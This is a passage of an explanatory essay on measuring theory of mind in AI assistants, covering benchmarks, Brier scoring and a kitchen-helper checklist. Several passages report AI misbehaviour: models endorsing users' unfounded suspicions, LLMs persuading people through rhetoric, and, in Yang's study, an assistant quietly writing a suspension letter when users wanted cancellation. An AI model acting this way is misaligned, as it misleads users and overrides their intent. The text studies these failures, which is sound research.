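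The scores on the third question may make the problem look worse than it is. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Was it a sensible thing for Mary to do?" or "Was it a good idea, given the mould?", and a model that takes it the second way will get it wrong even if it understood Mary. But most models also did badly on the second question, which isn't ambiguous in this way.

The most effective remedy was to show the model its own answer to the first question before asking the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging behaviour. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on prediction but only 42.2% on judgement. Telling the models to think step by step helped much less. A designer can apply this remedy by having the helper write down what the cook believes before it predicts what the cook will do.

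These models are no longer the best available, but the gap still appears in recent tests of smaller ones. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same stories to three models small enough for many developers to run themselves. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the person's state of mind raised its prediction score to 63.2%. Showing it answered examples instead raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%, so an improvement on one kind of question can hide a loss on another. Without either kind of help, Llama averaged 51.5% over all three kinds of question, which hides how widely its scores differed. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the scores separately.

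The exact figures also depend on how the test is run. In Gu and colleagues' results, the same Llama model scored 88.1% on knowledge, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. The teams used the same stories, so the difference probably comes from how each team asked the questions and scored the answers.

### Acting well on a prediction

An agent can predict its partner correctly and still respond badly. In 2024 Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it sensibly. They had LLMs play simple repeated games, such as rock, paper, scissors, with programmed partners. Against a partner who always plays rock, literal theory of mind means predicting rock, and functional theory of mind means playing paper. The models they tested could often predict the partner's move but struggled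 to adapt to it, even when the partner's strategy was extremely simple.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gives the agent its partner's preferences, so the agent doesn't have to infer them. In one task, an assistant manages someone's calendar and receives a meeting request from another agent. The assistant can call a function that returns how much its user values each time slot. Leading models arranged most of the meetings, but consistently accepted worse times than they could have got. Suppose a helper knows that dinner at seven is worth 10 points to the cook and dinner at nine is worth 3, and a guest's assistant proposes nine. If the helper agrees at once, it completes its task but loses the cook 7 points, even though its model of the cook is perfect.

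### Scoring a model of one partner

Accuracy, the share of best guesses that turn out right, doesn't reflect how confident the helper was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does. Each dish counts as 1 if the cook made it and 0 if not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the helper gave the dishes. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong dish scores 2.

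On the evening when the cook went to the fridge and then asked for a bowl, if the dish turns out to be a salad, the score after the request is 0.09² + 0.34² + (1 − 0.57)² = 0.31.

| Evidence so far | Soup | Omelette | Salad | Score if it is a salad | Score if it is an omelette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trip to the fridge | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
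| Request for a bowl | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

After the trip to the fridge, the helper's best guess was an omelette. This is an error when measured by accuracy, but the helper gets some credit under the Brier score for having nearly ruled out soup. The last column shows why one evening isn't enough to judge whether a model is good. If the cook had been making an omelette and happened to beat the eggs in a bowl, the same sensible reasoning would have made the score worse.

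The helper can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If it has a 57% chance of being right about the salad but claims 100%, it will score 0 on 57% of such evenings and 2 on the rest, an average of 0.86. Reporting its actual probabilities gives a better (lower) average of 0.55.

Calibration is a narrower test, which checks, for example, whether the helper is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% sure. A helper can pass and still be useless. If the cook makes soup on half of all evenings, an omelette on 30% and a salad on 20%, a helper that repeats those figures every night is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.62. Noting whether the cook starts at the fridge or the cupboard would lower that to 0.43, provided the helper is right about how cooks move around the kitchen. Scoring better than those fixed frequencies would is therefore a better sign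 of a working partner model than calibration alone.

Measuring calibration for a single partner takes a long time. Over 20 evenings, a perfectly calibrated helper that is always 60% sure could easily be right 8 to 16 times, or 40% to 80% of the time. Over 100 evenings, the likely range narrows to 50% to 70%. Pooling results from many cooks is faster, but the pooled figure can look fine even when the helper is far too sure about one cook and not sure enough about another. For emotions and personality, both scores usually measure agreement with what people say about themselves.

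A partner model also should not always become more confident as it gets more evidence. In Zhang, Wu and Jokinen's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, ten people watched robots choose between a red and a blue charging station. One robot kept going to the red station, which was always closer. Only the last of the five pictures revealed that it preferred blue. The researchers' Bayesian model, which was not tuned to match people's ratings, gave similar but more cautious ones. A test that includes sequences like this can show whether a helper becomes certain through repetition alone.

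### A simulated person with a known motive

Nobody can look up a real person's motive, which makes it difficult to score an assistant's guess about one. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, from November 2026, gets round this by simulating the people:

1. The researchers give one simulated character, the target, a hidden motive.
2. The target interacts with other characters, one of whom represents the user.
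3. The user's character describes what happened to the assistant under test and asks for its opinion.
4. The assistant infers the target's motive, and the researchers compare its answer with the one they set.

The researchers can also change the user's personality, for example by making the user more insecure, to see how a slanted account affects the answer.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers tested 12 LLMs and released a dataset of more than 20,000 examples. The models were clearly less accurate when they had only the user's account than when they could observe everything that happened. They did worse still when the account was biased, and sometimes endorsed unfounded suspicions. They also needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer. Longer conversations let them ask questions but didn't reliably help, because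 the models tended to stick to what they had already said, which reinforced their first mistake.

Suppose the cook tells the helper that a housemate used the last eggs out of spite. The helper should record this only as the cook's belief, or it will take the cook's side against a housemate who may just have been hungry.

The framework tests how well an assistant understands someone its partner describes, which is harder than understanding the partner. Its main weakness is that programs play all the characters. Real people often have several motives at once, and a program told to be secretly helpful may show that motive more or less plainly than a person would.

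### Does the model improve joint work?

Suppose the helper again earns 10 points for preparing for the right dish. If it always prepares for soup, the cook's most frequent choice, it averages 5.0 points an evening. If it uses inverse planning, it prepares for an omelette when the cook starts at the fridge and for soup when the cook starts at the cupboard, and it averages 7.0 points. The partner model seems to be worth 2 points an evening.

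But a helper could make the same choices and also earn 7.0 without representing the cook's goals, by following a simple rule: get out the frying pan when the cook goes to the fridge, and the big pot when the cook goes to the cupboard. The two helpers would differ only if something changed. For example, if someone moved the eggs to the cupboard, a helper that planned with the new layout would adjust, while one that followed the rule would keep getting out the wrong pan. A fair test therefore has to include a helper that follows a simple rule as well as one with no information.

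#### When a simpler improvement does the work

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*. They used recordings of pairs of people playing a version of Minecraft in which each player knew only part of the plan for making an object and had to learn the rest from the other by chat. Every 75 seconds, the players answered questions about what they thought their partner knew and was making. The researchers used a model to predict which steps each player was missing.

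An earlier study had suggested that features learned from those questions about the partner's mind would help. Bortoletto and colleagues represented the plans as networks of linked steps and considered only the links allowed by the game's plan structure. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | A player's own missing steps | The partner's missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, no mental-state features | 27.7 | 65.4 |
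| Earlier model, all mental-state features | 27.9 | 66.8 |
| New model, no mental-state features | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| New model, all mental-state features | 57.1 | 56.6 |

The new method doubled the score for a player's own missing steps but did worse on the partner's. Mental-state features made no statistically significant difference to either model. Almost all of the gain came instead from using knowledge of the game to leave out impossible links. Without that restriction, the new model scored only 23.7 on a player's own missing steps.

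This result leaves open whether an accurate partner model would be useful, because the features contained little information about what players intended. The model's best F1 score for guessing what a player was making was 13.4, against 46 for the players themselves. The task was also to predict what was missing from recorded games, and nobody worked with the model.

#### Instructions and live teamwork

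The instruction-inference task from Saad and colleagues comes closer to joint work, because the assistant has to fetch keys and open doors. It also measures whether the assistant inferred the right intention separately from whether its actions and plan were the best available. But a program played the partner, and the 52 people took the assistant's role. The study compared LLMs with people, and compared two kinds of prompt, one with seven examples of the desired reasoning and one with two worked problems. No assistant did the same task without a partner model, so the study can't show how much a partner model adds.

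In 2024, Shao Zhang and colleagues tested live teamwork between people and an LLM agent in a shared workspace where both acted in real time. According to Saad and colleagues' summary, giving the agent theory of mind improved understanding but not the team's performance. In fast work, a human partner may be able to see what needs doing without the agent modelling them.

Some assistants that model their partners have helped real people. The Lunar Lander players crashed less with an assistant that used a model of what they expected the keys to do, and Minecraft players preferred Laidlaw's assistant to one trained by imitation. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the partner model. The Lunar Lander players, for example, might have improved as much if the game had run more slowly.

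#### Unfamiliar partners

A partner model should be most useful when an agent works with someone new, because the two have no shared habits. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup together. They found that an agent trained the usual way, with many simulated partners, tends to settle on a single strategy that works passably with everyone.

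Their system instead groups the simulated partners by how well they can stand in for one another, and trains one specialist for each group. If two pairs each score 100, then score 40 and 60 after swapping partners, their similarity is (40 + 60) / (100 + 100) = 0.5. When the system meets a new partner, a neural network estimates their intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the system uses the estimates to choose a specialist.

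Choosing a specialist by the partner's intentions worked better than using the single agent in Overcooked. In a simpler signalling game, the two did about equally well when there were few training partners, but the advantage grew as the partners became more varied. Choosing a specialist at random did worse, so the choice mattered. But part of the gain must come from having specialists at all, and there are other ways to choose between them. Earlier systems pick whichever known strategy best explains the partner's recent moves, and this is the simpler method that choosing by intentions needs to outperform. All the partners were programs, which are more consistent than people.

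Some systems manage without an explicit partner model, as van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn show in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (2025). In a negotiation game called Coloured Trails, a model that had learned statistical patterns from human play did about as well as one that reasoned about the other player's mind. In cooperative counting tasks, players needed to think about each other at first but could stop once they had agreed on a strategy, as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. A kitchen helper may likewise need its model of the cook most in the first week, and again whenever the cook does something new.

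Good results with people don't show that an agent has a partner model. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* describes three persuasion experiments in which LLMs either knew the target's state of mind or had to find it out. When the target was programmed to respond only to rational argument, the LLMs excelled if they had the information but fell below chance if they had to ask for it. With human targets, they were more persuasive than human persuaders in both conditions. They could do this through rhetoric, without finding out what the person thought.

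### Changes of goal and corrections

A partner who changes plans halfway is a hard test, because the helper's earlier evidence supports the old goal. Suppose the helper is 99% sure the cook is making a salad, with 0.5% each for soup and an omelette. The cook then puts the big pot on the stove, which the helper considers 90% likely if the cook is making soup and 2% likely otherwise. If the helper assumes that goals never change, its probability for soup rises only to 18%. If it allows a 10% chance that the cook has just switched to one of the other two dishes, the probability rises to 72%.

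Language models also have difficulty with such changes. Saxena and colleagues included DynToM, a test of tracking how people's states of mind change over a series of scenes. Each question has seven or eight possible answers, so guessing would score about 13%. Their three small models scored 13%, 20% and 36%. The best remedy for each model raised these scores to 14%, 33% and 40%, so even the best model was still wrong more than half the time.

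*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes how an assistant's accumulated understanding of a user can override what the user is asking for now. Yang reproduced the pattern in six models, then studied its effects on 360 people. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% of participants sent that letter. Eleven of them still said their final intention was to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched what they wanted. Measuring only task completion would therefore have favoured the assistant that quietly changed the letter.

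### A checklist for an assessor

Mirsky and colleagues recommend testing whether partner models improve anticipation, clarification and recovery from misunderstanding, over time and with different partners, instead of relying on isolated questions about minds. For the kitchen helper, that could mean five checks:

1. **Compare it with no model.** Run the same helper with its partner model switched off, and again with a simple rule or the cook's usual habits in its place. Measure what the cook cares about, such as how soon dinner is ready and how often the cook has to step in. If the simple version does as well, the partner model isn't worth the questions it asks or the data it stores.

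2. **Use unfamiliar partners.** Test it with people who had no part in its training, including beginners and experts, and don't rely on simulated cooks. Report the results for the people it serves worst as well as the average, and compare the first evening with the tenth.

3. **Have the partner change goal midway.** Ask some cooks to switch dishes without announcing it, and count how many actions pass before the helper follows. Include evenings with no switch, because a helper that changes its mind at every odd movement would otherwise look quick to adapt.

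4. **Check calibration.** Record the helper's probabilities before the answer is known, and compare its Brier score with the score for the cook's usual habits. Keep goals, skills and feelings separate, since a helper may be well calibrated about dinner and badly overconfident about moods.

5. **See whether corrections take hold.** Have the cook say "No, it's soup", then check what the helper does next, what it does ten minutes later and what it has stored the following day. It should stop preparing the salad tonight without concluding that the cook has gone off salad. Judge this by what the helper actually does, because a cook may accept the wrong thing without noticing.
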